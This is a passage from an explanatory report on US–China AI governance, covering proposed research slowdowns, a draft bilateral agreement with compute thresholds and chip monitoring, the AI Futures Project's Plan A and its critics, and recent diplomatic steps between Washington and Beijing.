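Amodei's proposed waiting period would cause a delay of about two months, which is shorter than a seven-month lead. A 15% research cap would add a year, which is long enough to lose that lead unless China slows down too.

Amodei's November essay hardly mentions international coordination, so Lifland infers that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. If he is right, the American lead is too short by every estimate, including the estimate that China would lag by 13 to 14 months without copying.

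He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Pausing first would give up some of the American lead before China had agreed to anything. But the AI Futures Project argued in August that China would also slow down, because it would have worse American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

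China also regulates AI. In 2023 its companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Approval has since become more like registration, and companies spend most of their testing effort on political and social content. These rules do little about catastrophic risk, but they have given Beijing the staff and procedures to hold up a model if it decides cyberattacks are as serious a threat as dissent.

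### What an agreement would contain

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement that a council of the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train another model like it, but people could keep using existing models.

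To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Smaller groups of chips could stay elsewhere, because even 16 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in the monitored facilities.

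The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make these limits less effective, as they would any compute threshold. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and probably the hardest to verify, because people can come up with better algorithms without a data center.

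A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which the draft compares to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Countries outside the agreement could not buy chips or the machines to make them, but they could get access to AI infrastructure by joining. Without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years. They admit that the plan would give up the American lead and that neither government is ready to accept it.

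The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less restrictive because it would allow much more progress before a halt. According to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research transparent and let other companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at the level of a human genius in the middle of the decade while researchers worked on alignment. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that audited sites would hold 98.5% of the world's AI chips.

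The missing 1.5% could still matter, because 1.5% of the 18.9 million American and Chinese chips that CSIS counted is about 280,000 chips. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four days. Hiding that many chips in one place would be very hard because they would use so much electricity, but scattered chips could still run smaller experiments.

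Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A allows about three years to go from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's chips. The project concedes in its own assessment that many of the systems it needs don't exist yet. Each side would also have to trust the other to be honest in its first declaration of how many chips it has, and not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory, so a deal about chips could hardly leave it out.

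### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

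Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

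None of this limits how either country trains, studies or releases models. The staged version of Scher and colleagues' agreement begins with transparency and confidence-building, so the incident channel could be a first step towards something stronger. Chip controls may make the next steps harder, because they give Beijing a reason to doubt American motives. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times in September that American talk of slowing down was a way to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.
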